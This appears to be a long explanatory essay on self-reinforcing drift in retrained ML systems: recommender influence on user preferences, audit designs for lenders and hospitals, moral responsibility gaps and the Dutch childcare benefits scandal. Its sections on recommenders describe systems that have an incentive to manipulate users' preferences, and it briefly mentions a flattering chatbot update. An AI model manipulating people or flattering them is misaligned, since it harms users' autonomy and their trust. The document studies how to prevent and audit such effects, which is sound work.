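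They draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. For a single decision, a system has an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows runs from its action through that thing to its reward. Their path-specific objective cuts this path when it calculates the reward. If Z is the delicate part of the world and ā is a default action, the system scores each action *a* by

U(a, Z_ā)

Z_ā is the value that Z would have had under the default action. If the default in Bob's case is inaction, the system would score every conspiracy video as Bob would have if he had never seen one. Each video would score −100 at every step, however much Bob had come to enjoy them. Carroll and colleagues class this as a natural-shift aim.

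The objective doesn't reward the system for keeping Bob's views fixed. Krueger and colleagues explain that this matters because people also change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence, and a system with an incentive to preserve preferences would have a reason to interfere with those changes.

Removing an incentive leaves side effects in place, so Farquhar and colleagues also assume what they call stability, meaning that the delicate part is unlikely to be harmed by actions that aren't aimed at it. They compare a stable part to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives random fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically when influences pull them in many directions. The change in X users' policy opinions within seven weeks is a reason for caution. Carroll and colleagues argue that many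 real settings don't appear stable, and cite the simulated recommender in the path-specific paper itself as an example.

The score is also hard to calculate. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments generally cannot identify these path-specific effects beyond a single step. To score a tenth video, the system would need to know how Bob would react if he had experienced every effect of the first nine except the change in his views. No experiment can create that situation, so the score has to come from a causal model, and any error in that model distorts what the system aims at.

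### Earlier and later selves

Carroll and colleagues trace this problem to Derek Parfit, whose book *Reasons and Persons* (1984) is also the source of the poet example. Parfit doubted that anyone could evaluate a life from outside time, because every evaluation is made at a particular time. Under the "present-aim theory" he discussed, a person should act on their current aims and give no special weight to their future ones. This resembles the initial-reward aim, particularly if the system replans at every step. Under the rival "self-interest theory", a person should give up a present desire whenever following it would make their life go worse overall. That theory is harder to turn into a formula, because someone must first define what is best.

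Later philosophers disagree about whether a rational choice between selves is possible. Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that a decision which changes the self also changes the standard for judging it, and L. A. Paul and Agnes Callard developed similar views. Richard Pettigrew replied that people can take a weighted average of what their different selves want. If Bob's conspiracy-theorist self has weight *w*, the content scores 200w − 100 at each step and inaction scores 10 − 110w, so the content scores higher once *w* exceeds about 0.35. A fixed weight would at least make the choice explicit, but if the weight reflected how long Bob spent in each state, the system could raise it by showing him more videos. Carroll and colleagues consider Pettigrew's approach a significant step forward but doubt that anyone knows how to choose the weights for a long series of decisions.

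There is a similar disagreement about nudges, small changes in how an institution presents a choice. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein held that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it made them better off. Pettigrew objected that manipulation could produce that judgement, and argued that people should approve of the nudge both before and after it. ParetoUD extends his condition to every possible self. That makes it safer against manipulation but also more restrictive, because a self that nobody would want to become can block a change that the actual earlier and later selves both welcome.

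### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. They think influence on preferences is unavoidable and often welcome, but should be limited. Their system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being subject to several constraints. It should avoid setting the person's short-term wants against their deeper values, and the person should be able to endorse the result in hindsight. It should not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind their preferences. When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

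The remaining constraint is a budget for influence. In the notation used for Bob, with π for the system's policy and π₀ for a baseline policy, the gap in preferences at time *t* is

Δ_t = d(E_π[c_t], E_π₀[c_t])

Here *d* measures the distance between the two averages. The sum of the gaps over time must not exceed a budget B, and no single gap may exceed a limit δ_max. The baseline can be something other than inaction. For an educational system, it could be what a human tutor would have done.

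The budget is easier to work with than an outright ban on influence, but its effect depends on how long it runs and what it compares. Because it adds up the gaps at every step, a lasting change keeps using it up. A permanent shift of 2 exhausts a budget of 100 after 50 steps, even if nothing further changes. A fixed budget therefore rules out nearly all lasting influence by a system in use for years. But a budget that restarts with every new version allows the slow drift of the monthly feed. The formula also compares averages. If a company applied it across all its users, a feed that pushed half of them to one political extreme and half to the other could show no gap. The definition of influence in Carroll and colleagues would count this as influence because it compares whole distributions.

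The constraint on factual error may be the most useful addition because it can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. If the conspiracy theories are false, showing them to Bob violates the constraint, but a nudge to exercise need not mislead Diana. The constraint on looking back would not protect Bob, because he ends up glad he saw the videos. Somebody still has to decide what counts as an error, and Kanwal and Tran limit the constraint to questions of fact and urge caution where reliable evidence is scarce. They also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence. Their proposal is a sketch without experiments, and it leaves open how to measure preferences and how large the budget should be.

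People can also limit a system's influence themselves. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who ignore some recommendations so that their original preferences don't change too much, and it cites surveys in which people report choosing content strategically. Ignoring recommendations requires no agreement about the system's aim, and it might help Bob while he still has his ordinary views. But he would have to notice that his views were changing before he stopped objecting to the change.

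## How can an audit show that a system caused the drift?

An auditor who suspects that a lender's model has pushed borrowers into default can see only one history, in which the lender used the model. The drift that the model caused is the difference between this history and one in which the lender acted differently and everything else stayed the same. Nobody has records of that second history, so the auditor needs a stand-in for it. The auditor also has to decide whether the lender in that history had no model, never retrained the one it had, or retrained it more cautiously. Whether the model looks harmful may depend on which alternative the auditor chooses.

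### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose a lender knows only one thing about its applicants, the share *x* of their income that goes to existing debts. Its model uses *x* to predict the probability of default, ŷ, and the lender charges a higher interest rate when ŷ is higher. In world A the interest rate has no effect on default, and in world B it does.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
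| True default rate | 0.6x | 0.3x + 0.5ŷ |
| Model that retraining settles on | ŷ = 0.6x | ŷ = 0.6x |
| Predicted default rate at x = 0.5 | 30% | 30% |
| Actual default rate at x = 0.5 | 30% | 30% |
| Default rate had the lender priced for a 20% risk | 30% | 25% |
| Default rate had the lender charged its lowest price | 30% | 15% |

In world B the lender's prices cause half of all defaults, but the records are identical in both worlds. The model is also stable and correct in both, so auditors who check its accuracy will find nothing wrong in either, as with the earlier lender whose forecasts came true.

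*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a medical version. A patient's risk is 50 percent without treatment and 10 percent with full treatment, and doctors treat in proportion to the risk score. Retraining could settle on a score of 30 percent. That score is accurate because it leads doctors to give a mild treatment, which lowers the risk to 30 percent, but the patient needed stronger treatment because the untreated risk was 50 percent.

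This is the difficulty with loan files that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved to be general. The auditor wants to know

E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

This is the average outcome Y among people with features *x* if someone set their prediction to ŷ. The word "do" marks an intervention rather than a prediction the model happened to make. Because the model always gives applicants with x = 0.5 the same prediction, 30 percent, even unlimited records would contain no data for the last two rows of the table.

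The researchers identify three situations in which the records are sufficient. In the first, the predictions include some randomness. If the lender sometimes gives applicants with x = 0.5 the price for a 20 percent risk, 30 percent of those who get that price will default in world A and 25 percent in world B. The records still can't be used to determine what would happen at prices these applicants had no chance of getting.

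Records can also be enough without an experiment when the model is more complicated than the process it describes. Suppose the predictions follow a curve as debt rises, and the auditor knows that the direct effect of debt on default is a straight line. Any bend in the default rate must then come from the predictions. However, an auditor will rarely know the shape of the direct effect.

Finally, many systems sort people into a few classes, such as price bands. An applicant just above a boundary is almost identical to one just below it but pays noticeably more, so a jump in defaults there shows the effect of the price. Duarte and Fonseca's study of credit scores used a similar break at the 14-day limit. Away from the boundary, the method works only if the effects of features and price are additive.

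All three methods need the predictions, which few public datasets include. Adding the predictions can also make an analysis less accurate. When Mendler-Dünner and colleagues simulated a case with insufficient records, an analysis that included the predictions forecast a new model's effects worse than one that ignored them.

### Leaving some people out

The most direct way to estimate what would have happened without the system is to keep a randomly chosen group outside its influence. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose such a holdout set for medical risk scores, mainly to give engineers retraining data that the scores haven't influenced. Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin makes less likely. Doctors would treat women in the holdout set according to ordinary good practice, without receiving a score for them. Women who got no aspirin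 because of a low score can't replace this group, because they were selected by score rather than at random.

An auditor can use the same group to measure the system's effect. If the condition becomes more common among all women, the cause is probably external. If the gap between women with and without scores changes from year to year, the system is more likely to be the cause.

The women in the holdout set are at a disadvantage because their doctors have less information. Under simplifying assumptions, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the total harm from this approach need only grow in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients. With eight times as many patients, the total harm is four times as high and the harm per patient is halved. If retraining leaves everyone with a biased score, the total harm grows in proportion to the number of patients. The researchers conclude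 that going without a holdout set is often less ethical than having one.

*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of choosing a holdout set, the group of patients who go without a score. A lottery among all patients gives the most representative data, but nobody has agreed to go without a score. A lottery among hospitals gives everyone in a hospital the same care, but patients' care depends on where they live. Asking for volunteers respects consent, but volunteers differ from other patients, so the next model may work less well for everyone else. Chislett and colleagues add that consent does not justify a holdout set if going without the score could seriously harm people.

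A holdout group is also less useful if the system affects its members indirectly. Suppose an employment service uses a model to offer job training. If it trains one percent of unemployed people, they may find work sooner, partly by taking jobs that others would have got. Comparing the trained and untrained groups would then overstate the benefit of training everyone, because the programme left the untrained group worse off. On a social network, people without the algorithmic feed still read posts by friends who have it, so comparing the two groups would make the feed's effect look too small.

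Assigning whole towns or schools by lottery reduces this problem, because most contacts are within the same group. But 20 towns of 1,000 people provide much less information than 20,000 people chosen separately, because events such as a factory closure affect a whole town at once. No comparison within one country can detect effects that reach everyone, such as a change in what publishers write.

### Randomising the outputs

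A company can instead keep everyone in the system and vary its outputs at random. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose the simplest version, which an institution can run before it has a model. A coin flip assigns each person one of two predictions, the institution acts on it, and a standard statistical test compares the outcomes. If α₀ and α₁ are the outcome rates under the two predictions, the number of people needed in each group is about

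N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

The constant 3.841 corresponds to a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. If 10 percent of people default under one prediction and 12 percent under the other, N is about 1,880. With groups of that size, the test has about an even chance of detecting the difference. An 80 percent chance requires about 3,800 people per group. Halving the difference roughly quadruples both group sizes.

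Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the test on data from the fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items at random on the left, in the centre or on the right of its page. Position had a detectable effect on clicks in the men's data but not in the women's. The effect was so small that the test detected it in only about half of the samples of 100,000 displays from the men's data. The researchers know of no dataset collected specifically to study this kind of effect. They suggest that where an effect is too subtle to detect and experiments are too costly or unethical, it may be wrong to deploy a model unless some other method of detection works. This rule would put the burden of proof on the party that wants to use the model, though few institutions would accept one so strict.

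The test compares averages, so it can miss effects that cancel out. For example, a high interest rate might push some borrowers into default and frighten others into paying on time. Outcomes can also take years to arrive. The auditor then has to wait or rely on early outcomes, which may be unrepresentative.

Most hospitals would not accept a coin flip that ignores a patient's condition. A milder design adds small random changes to the model's output and logs the output each person received, along with the probability of each possible output. The auditor can then give more weight to the rarer outputs, as in the earlier repairs for police and loan data. In simulations with 200,000 records, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that a little noise was enough to separate the effect of predictions from that of features. But this method measures only the effects of small changes, so the researchers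 advise moving to new models gradually. They also say that regulation keeps lenders from setting interest rates at random, though some lenders did so in the experiments in Mexico and South Africa.

Random policing is harder to defend than random pricing. Sending officers to a street at random may expose residents to stops that nothing about the street justifies, and taking officers away may leave victims waiting longer for help. A police force could randomize only among places that its forecast ranks about equally, or between two maps it would be willing to use anyway, as in the Los Angeles trial. The results would then apply only to those places or to the difference between those maps.

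*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) proposes varying predictions over time to help separate self-induced drift from external drift. Its method divides the range of a feature into blocks, gives neighbouring blocks opposite predictions in a checkerboard pattern, and reverses the pattern after a set period. If the data change along with the pattern, the predictions are the likely cause, since an external event such as a recession would not follow that pattern. During the test, however, the pattern replaces the model, so people receive predictions that have little to do with their cases.

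### Comparisons over time

In a staggered rollout, some places receive a system before others, so an auditor can compare the two groups. Suppose a bank introduces a model in its northern branches in January and in its southern ones in July. By the end of June, the default rate has risen from 10 to 14 percent in the north and from 10 to 13 percent in the south. If both regions would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the model added one percentage point to the northern rate. Choosing the order at random makes this assumption more plausible, and no region has to go without a useful system permanently. But the comparison ends in July, when the southern branches also get the model, so it misses harm that takes longer than six months to appear.

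A company can also keep an older model running. If the old version only calculates predictions in the background, the auditor can see how the model has changed, for example that the current version rates the same applicants' risk two points higher than the version from three years ago. This doesn't show how the change affected borrowers, because they all paid prices set by the current version. To measure that, the company has to let the old version set real prices for a randomly chosen group.

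Even then, the comparison measures the whole effect of retraining, including useful adjustments to events such as a recession. To isolate the feedback loop, the company could retrain another version on the same dates, using only data from a holdout group large enough to train on. That version would adjust to the recession but could not learn from the system's own effects, provided those effects did not reach the group.

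Automated test accounts, such as those in the YouTube study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, give an outsider a fixed point of comparison. If the same scripted accounts watch the same videos every month and the recommendations change, the accounts' viewing behavior can't be the reason. The platform may have retrained its model, or the supply of videos may have changed. An auditor can't use test accounts to measure how the recommendations affect people.

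In a simulation, an auditor can run both histories, but the results depend on the rules someone wrote for how people respond. Simulation is more useful for planning an audit, because it can show whether the chosen method would detect a harm of a given size. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) used it this way for a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors in the simulation tended to offer follow-up appointments to patients the model rated as high risk, which changed the outcomes. Monitoring that ignored these appointments was among the fastest methods at detecting a decline in the model's performance in some settings and among the slowest in others.

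Feng and colleagues compared six methods that accounted for the appointments. Those that checked for overconfident predictions in any subgroup were consistently the best at detecting a decline. Randomising the appointments removes a bias, but it sped up detection only when the decline concerned the option that doctors otherwise chose less often.

### Measuring a search engine's power from outside

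Most of these methods require the company's cooperation. An outsider can sometimes get further by measuring how strongly a company is able to influence people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define this ability as

P = the maximum over actions *f* of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

U is the set of the system's users, and |U| is the number of users. For each person *u*, z(u) is the behaviour of interest under the current system, such as hours spent watching a certain kind of video. z_f(u) is what that behaviour would be if the company took action *f*, such as changing its ranking. The formula averages the distance between z(u) and z_f(u) over all users, then takes the action with the largest average.

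The definition doesn't require anyone to know the company's goals or to define its market, which is often difficult for online platforms. In the researchers' theoretical model, a monopoly has the most power, personalisation increases a company's power, and two companies that offer perfect substitutes have none. A company with little power can gain little from steering people and has to predict them as they are.

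The formula measures each person's change before averaging, so opposite changes don't cancel out. An experiment can't observe the same person under both systems, so it compares group averages, where opposite changes can cancel out. It also tests only some of the possible actions. For both reasons, an experiment generally gives a lower limit on performative power.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured such a limit for online search. They wrote a browser extension that rearranged results on Google and Bing before the user saw them, and 85 volunteers used it between September 2023 and January 2024. The extension randomly chose the arrangement for each search. It recorded the position of each click but not the search terms or the sites people visited. The cleaned data contained 45,625 clicks, almost 99 percent of them on Google.

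| Change on Google | Effect on clicks on the top result |
|---|---|
| Moved down one place | Fell from 43% to 24% of clicks |
| Moved down two places | Fell by 27 percentage points |
| Moved down one place, with adverts and shopping boxes added above | Fell by 66% |

The last figure covers only searches that normally show a shopping box, 3.2 percent of the total. On average, whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks. Each of these rankings was therefore close to a stable point, and a platform that checked its ranking against clicks would have found that the two largely matched. The order still mattered, since Google's usual first result drew more clicks in first place than the others did when moved there.

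The volunteers were people the researchers knew or contacted directly, so they may not represent the public. But in its case against Google, the European Commission had found an effect of similar size for a two-place drop in the United Kingdom. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the 66 percent figure to estimate that Google could redirect about 30 percent of a rival shopping site's traffic. They call the estimate conservative, but it depends on assumptions about how much of the site's traffic comes from Google and how high the site usually ranks.

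The extension shows how much influence an auditor can measure without access to a company's systems. However, it measured only immediate clicks, not whether people's habits changed or whether Google retrained on the results. It can show that one step in a feedback loop has a strong effect, but tracing the whole loop requires the company's records.

### Records and limits agreed in advance

An auditor who arrives three years after a system's release depends on what its engineers saved. The auditor needs at least a copy of every version and its training data, and a log of each output with its time and probability. The log should also show what staff did with each output and how the outcome entered the records. Plainfield's crime reports, for example, did not show how outcomes entered the records.

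*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that explains the decisions behind such records. Unlike model cards, a common form of documentation that describes a model at one moment, a Reward Report documents a system through its updates. Its six sections cover the system's basic details, aim, place among other institutions, technical design, evaluation and maintenance. The designers state what the reward includes, what they monitor but leave out of the reward, and why. They also describe how often they retrain the system and whether the data could be biased.

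The maintenance section is the most useful for tracing drift. It sets a date for the next review and lists events that would require an earlier one, such as a safety measure outside its limits or a demand from a group entitled to call for an audit. A changelog records each update and the reason for it. The example report covers BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 to learn from its users. One question in the report is which outputs, if any, would make the designers take the chatbot offline.

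A Reward Report makes it harder for a company to redefine success after a harm appears, but the company still writes the report itself. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) therefore presents the reports as a step towards certification in each field where such systems operate.

A limit that triggers a pause also needs a statistical rule. If a company runs 12 independent monthly tests, each with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, it has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. After a few false alarms, managers will be tempted to ignore the next alarm. Feng and colleagues used control charts, a tool from factory quality control, which add up small shortfalls over time and raise an alarm when the total crosses a line. A small but persistent problem can therefore trigger an alarm even if no single month looks unusual. They set the line to keep the risk of any false alarm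 over the whole monitoring period at 10 percent.

### An audit plan for one lender

Suppose a lender has 400,000 customers with revolving credit, which they can draw on and repay repeatedly. About 11 percent of them default within two years. Every quarter, the lender retrains its risk model and then resets each customer's interest rate. It wants an audit to determine whether the retraining causes defaults.

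To set a baseline, the lender saves a copy of its current model and any surviving records from before its first model. It then randomly assigns customers to three groups of 5,500, keeping members of the same household together.

| Group | Interest rate | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set by the retrained model, as usual | |
| 2 | Set by the saved model, but never above the retrained model's rate | Group 1 minus group 2: defaults caused by rate increases that retraining adds |
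| 3 | The lowest rate on the lender's price list | Group 1 minus group 3: defaults caused by charging more than the lowest rate |

Nobody in the three groups pays more than they would have paid without the audit. This makes the lottery easier to defend, but it means the audit can't measure the benefit of rate cuts that come from retraining. The lender leaves groups 2 and 3 out of its retraining data, so that their lower rates don't affect the model under audit.

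The three groups contain only people who already have credit. To learn about refusals, the lender also selects one in 20 applicants just below its cut-off by lottery, gives them a small credit line, and records the probability of selection. The low limit keeps a default from becoming a large debt.

Every month, the lender counts payments more than 60 days late as an early warning. Every quarter, an auditor compares defaults, interest rates and balances across the groups, and checks credit bureau files to see whether customers have fallen behind on debts elsewhere. The main comparison takes place after two years. Another follows a year later, because some people keep up with their payments for a long time by borrowing from relatives or selling possessions.

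**Stopping rule.** The lender stops retraining and returns to the saved model if, at any of the eight quarterly reviews, the default rate in group 1 exceeds that in group 2 by more than 2.5 standard errors. (A standard error is the typical size of a chance difference.) At the final review, this limit is about 1.5 percentage points. Over all eight reviews, the risk of a false alarm is at most about 5 percent, and the audit has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of two percentage points. Stopping early requires larger groups than a single test at the end, which would need only 3,800 customers per group. The lender writes down the rule before the lottery and gives someone outside the pricing team the power to enforce it.

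The plan would miss any effect that reaches all three groups. If competitors copied the lender's prices, for example, customers in every group would pay more for their other loans. A staggered rollout across regions might reveal this, but only if competitors also set prices by region.

The audit could also miss a weak loop. If customers responded to interest rates as little as the Mexican cardholders did, a ten-point rate increase caused by retraining would raise the default rate by only about 0.8 percentage points. Detecting that with the same rule would take about 33,000 customers per group. Many lenders don't have that many, although several could pool their results. If groups 1 and 2 finish with equal default rates, the auditor can rule out an effect larger than about 1.2 points with 95 percent confidence. An effect of half a point would still be possible, and would mean 2,000 additional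 defaults among 400,000 customers.

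## Who is morally responsible for drift that nobody intended?

Suppose the lender's audit finds that retraining raised the default rate by two percentage points, or 8,000 additional defaults among its 400,000 customers. The lender's system was then a cause of the harm, but that doesn't settle whether anyone deserves blame. Nobody at the lender wanted those defaults, and no engineer wrote a rule to raise interest rates until people stopped paying. Some philosophers think there may be nobody to blame in such cases, which leaves a responsibility gap.

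### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues for this view in roughly four steps:

1. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they had control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to act differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual specifies how the machine will behave, so the operator is responsible for the results of using it. If it behaves in some other way, the manufacturer is responsible.
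3. A machine that learns during use takes part of its behaviour from its surroundings, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
4. It is therefore unfair to blame either of them for what it does.

Ordinarily, someone who burns down their own house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias imagines a different case, in which an office lift keeps adjusting to the flow of passengers. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually minimise overall waiting time, but could not have predicted this particular wait. Nor could the manufacturer have removed all such errors, because the lift learns by trial and error. Matthias also considers it unrealistic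 to give up learning machines, because simpler programs can't do the same work.

### What an owner still controls

Most owners of retrained systems have more control than the maker of that lift. A lender's staff choose the data, objective and date for each retraining. They can compare the new model with the old one, try it on a few customers first, or keep the old one. If they retrain every quarter, they make these decisions twelve times in three years, each time with more evidence about the effects of earlier versions. A short cycle weakens this control. When Cursor updates its coding agent after five hours, it can't yet know about effects that take months to appear, but it chose the length of that cycle.

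The choice of objective matters even for the lift. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one setting makes each of 100 passengers wait 40 seconds, while another makes 99 of them wait 20 seconds and one wait 30 minutes. The average wait is 40 seconds under the first setting and 37.8 seconds under the second, so a lift that minimises the average will use the second and leave one passenger waiting 30 minutes. The manufacturer can foresee that this may happen, though not to whom, and can add a penalty for very long waits.

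The argument also sets too high a standard of knowledge for responsibility. Matthias dismisses statistical predictions because knowing how most lifts perform does not rule out errors. Yet people often blame others for creating a risk without expecting them to know who would get hurt. A driver who speeds past a school can be blamed without knowing which child will step into the road. Similarly, a lender can know that higher rates may push some borrowers into default, even if it can't predict which borrower will default in March.

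In a footnote, Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly disclosing their dangers, but he treats this as a separate issue. It is central to drift, because drift usually harms people through a pattern across thousands of decisions. The argument for a responsibility gap is stronger for a single freak output than for a pattern that continues through several retrainings.

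### When ignorance is no excuse

The lender may still be responsible for a pattern it never foresaw if it could have foreseen it. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, asks who, if anyone, is responsible for such harms. The philosopher Holly Smith gave the example of a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes with too much oxygen. The doctor doesn't know about the danger, but only because he hasn't kept up with his medical journal. Philosophers call this culpable ignorance. It doesn't excuse the harm, because it results from an earlier failure that the person is to blame for.

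With drift, the earlier failure is often that nobody kept a record or made a comparison. Police departments that used crime forecasts without logging patrols, for example, could not find out later whether the forecasts had skewed their data. How much blame such a failure deserves depends on what the check would have cost and whether it would have revealed the harm. A bank has little excuse for not keeping a copy of every model, since doing so is cheap, but a small lender may reasonably say that it couldn't afford to put thousands of customers on lower interest rates for three years for comparison.

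Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman have argued that ignorance is culpable much less often than people think. Suppose an engineer kept no logs because it never occurred to them that logs mattered. To blame the engineer for that ignorance, one would have to trace it to an earlier failure, and so on back to a moment when the engineer knowingly did wrong. Such moments may be rare. The argument is hard to refute, but it would equally excuse a surgeon who forgets a sponge inside a patient, so it gives no special excuse to the owners of learning machines. Anyone who thinks careless surgeons deserve blame can apply the same standard to a careless lender who owns such a machine.

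### How much of the gap remains

Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He argues that blame is only one way of holding people responsible, and that they may also have to explain themselves or change what they do in future. Peter Königs objects that people who believe in the gap have not made clear when it arises, or why it would be so bad if it did.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci think there are four responsibility gaps. In a culpability gap, which was Matthias's concern, nobody deserves blame. In a moral accountability gap, the people involved can't understand or explain their own part in what happened. In a public accountability gap, citizens can't get an explanation from the institutions that made the decisions. In an active responsibility gap, people aren't sufficiently aware of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil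 it. These gaps need different remedies. Better records would help a lender explain its borrowers' defaults, but they wouldn't make anyone blameworthy if everyone had taken reasonable care.

An institution can close the gap in active responsibility before any harm occurs. Before the first retraining, a lender can decide who will compare default rates, who may stop the retraining and who must answer borrowers' questions. OpenAI accepted such a duty when it took responsibility for interpreting its users' feedback correctly, though only after the flattering update. If the person with the duty neglects it, blame is as appropriate as for any other neglected duty, however unpredictable the model is. If nobody can take on the duty, the lender has a good reason not to retrain. It could still make predictions without accepting the gap, by using a fixed model or retraining only on data from a holdout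 group.

A smaller gap arguably remains. Suppose the lender ran the full audit, found no effect and carried on, but retraining was raising the default rate by half a percentage point. A larger audit might have found the effect, but there is a limit to how large an audit anyone can reasonably demand. If the lender did everything it should have, nobody deserves blame. But the borrowers' losses still differ from storm damage, because an institution built the system, profited from it and exposed them to a risk they had no say in.

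Königs reasonably asks why it would be so bad if nobody were to blame, since blameless harm is common and compensation doesn't require blame. Matthias observes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society often shares the cost, for example through taxes and insurance. That seems fair when a space agency loses a Mars rover in a sandstorm, but less so when a lender keeps the interest while its former customers or the public bear the losses. When nobody deserves blame, it is even more important to decide in advance who will pay.

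### Many hands and crumple zones

More often, blame is hard to assign because too many people had some control. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about public officials, called this the problem of many hands. In the 1990s Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing, where large teams build software from parts that other people wrote. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* also notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to say who was responsible when something goes wrong.

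At the lender, one team collects repayment records, another fits the model and a third sets interest rates. A manager approves each version after reading a report on its accuracy. Each of them can truthfully say that they did their own job and that the harm also depended on everyone else. But a person's blame does not shrink just because others share it. If the manager and the pricing team could each have noticed the rising defaults and stopped the retraining, both may deserve as much blame as if they had acted alone. Thompson, too, argued for judging officials individually instead of blaming only the person at the top or the organisation as a whole.

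Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who has little control over a system but absorbs the blame when it fails. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. A nurse could be blamed in this way for missing a case of sepsis after a retrained alarm has stopped sounding. Giving someone a duty in advance can have the same effect if they lack the information, time or authority to carry it out. Appointing an oversight officer who can't stop the retraining may mainly give the organisation someone to dismiss after harm occurs.

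### What users owe

As Matthias points out, the programmer of a learning machine passes some control to the machine's environment, including its users. This doesn't mean that users share the blame. Someone who gives a flattering reply a thumbs-up usually doesn't know how the company will use the rating and has no say in it. One rating among millions also makes no noticeable difference.

However, the small size of each contribution is not a complete excuse. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an imperceptible amount. Together they cause agony, and Parfit concludes that each of them acts wrongly. But most users, unlike the torturers, do not know what they are doing together.

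A user's duty depends on what they know and on how much their input affects other people. People who organise a campaign of false ratings to make a chatbot abusive share the blame for the result. Someone who knows that a company trains its chatbot on ratings has a modest reason not to give flattering answers high ratings. Professionals have a stronger duty, because their records become training data about other people. A doctor who enters a careless diagnosis, or a caseworker who wrongly marks an application as incorrect, may affect how the next model treats patients or applicants they will never meet.

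### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state reimburses part of the cost of childcare for parents who work or study, up to 96 percent for those on low incomes. About 583,000 households received this benefit, according to a report by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority. The state pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement later, so a mistake can leave a family in debt. From April 2013 to November 2019, the tax authority used a risk classification model to choose which applications for childcare and rent benefits its staff should check by hand.

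The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), a junior finance minister, explained the model in a letter to parliament. Staff supplied examples of correct and incorrect applications, and the model calculated how strongly features such as income or distance to the childcare provider were associated with mistakes. Every month it gave each pending application a score from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.05. Caseworkers checked as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for. Their findings were used as examples to train later versions of the model, which created a feedback loop.

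One of the model's features was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff included it partly because of a recent fraud case involving Bulgarians and partly because, in their experience, applicants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022) later wrote that this feature could never lead to selection on its own. The model also used a feature meant to show how long someone had been in the country. The people it selected were disproportionately single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality. The data protection authority ruled that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

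Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that a missing signature on a childcare contract was enough for the tax authority to reclaim everything parents had received, which could easily be tens of thousands of euros. If it had labelled the parents as fraudsters and they owed more than €3,000, it assumed by default that they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused to let them pay in instalments. Families fell into debt, and some lost their homes or broke up. The journalist Heikkilä describes a mother named Leysner, whose ordeal lasted nine years. She became depressed and burned out, and her son sometimes went to school with a hole in his shoe.

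The sources disagree about how selection by the model affected payments. Amnesty International says the tax authority suspended payments immediately. According to the Staatssecretaris van Financiën, new applicants could wait months for their first payment, but existing recipients kept receiving the old amount and had to wait only for any increase.

The cabinet resigned in January 2021 but stayed on as a caretaker government. Amnesty International cites a news report that public prosecutors would not open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The state promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused of fraud. By June 2021, 42,000 people had come forward and 19,000 had received at least that much, for a total of at least €570 million in public money. The data protection authority also fined the finance minister, so one part of the state had to pay another.

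In 2024 *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and the law"), the report of the parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service, blamed all three branches of government. The committee's findings and the ministry's letters show that many people had some control.

| Who | What they controlled | Their part in the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet | Draft laws and budgets | Wrote harsh laws and gave agencies a financial reason to look for fraud |
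| Parliament | Legislation and oversight | Passed the laws and pushed for toughness |
| Administrative courts | Appeals | Knew of the devastating results and failed to protect people |
| Benefits managers and analysts | The model's features, examples and monthly use | Paid too little attention to whom it selected |
| Caseworkers | The decision on each application | Applied the rules strictly, without knowing the score or why the model had selected someone |

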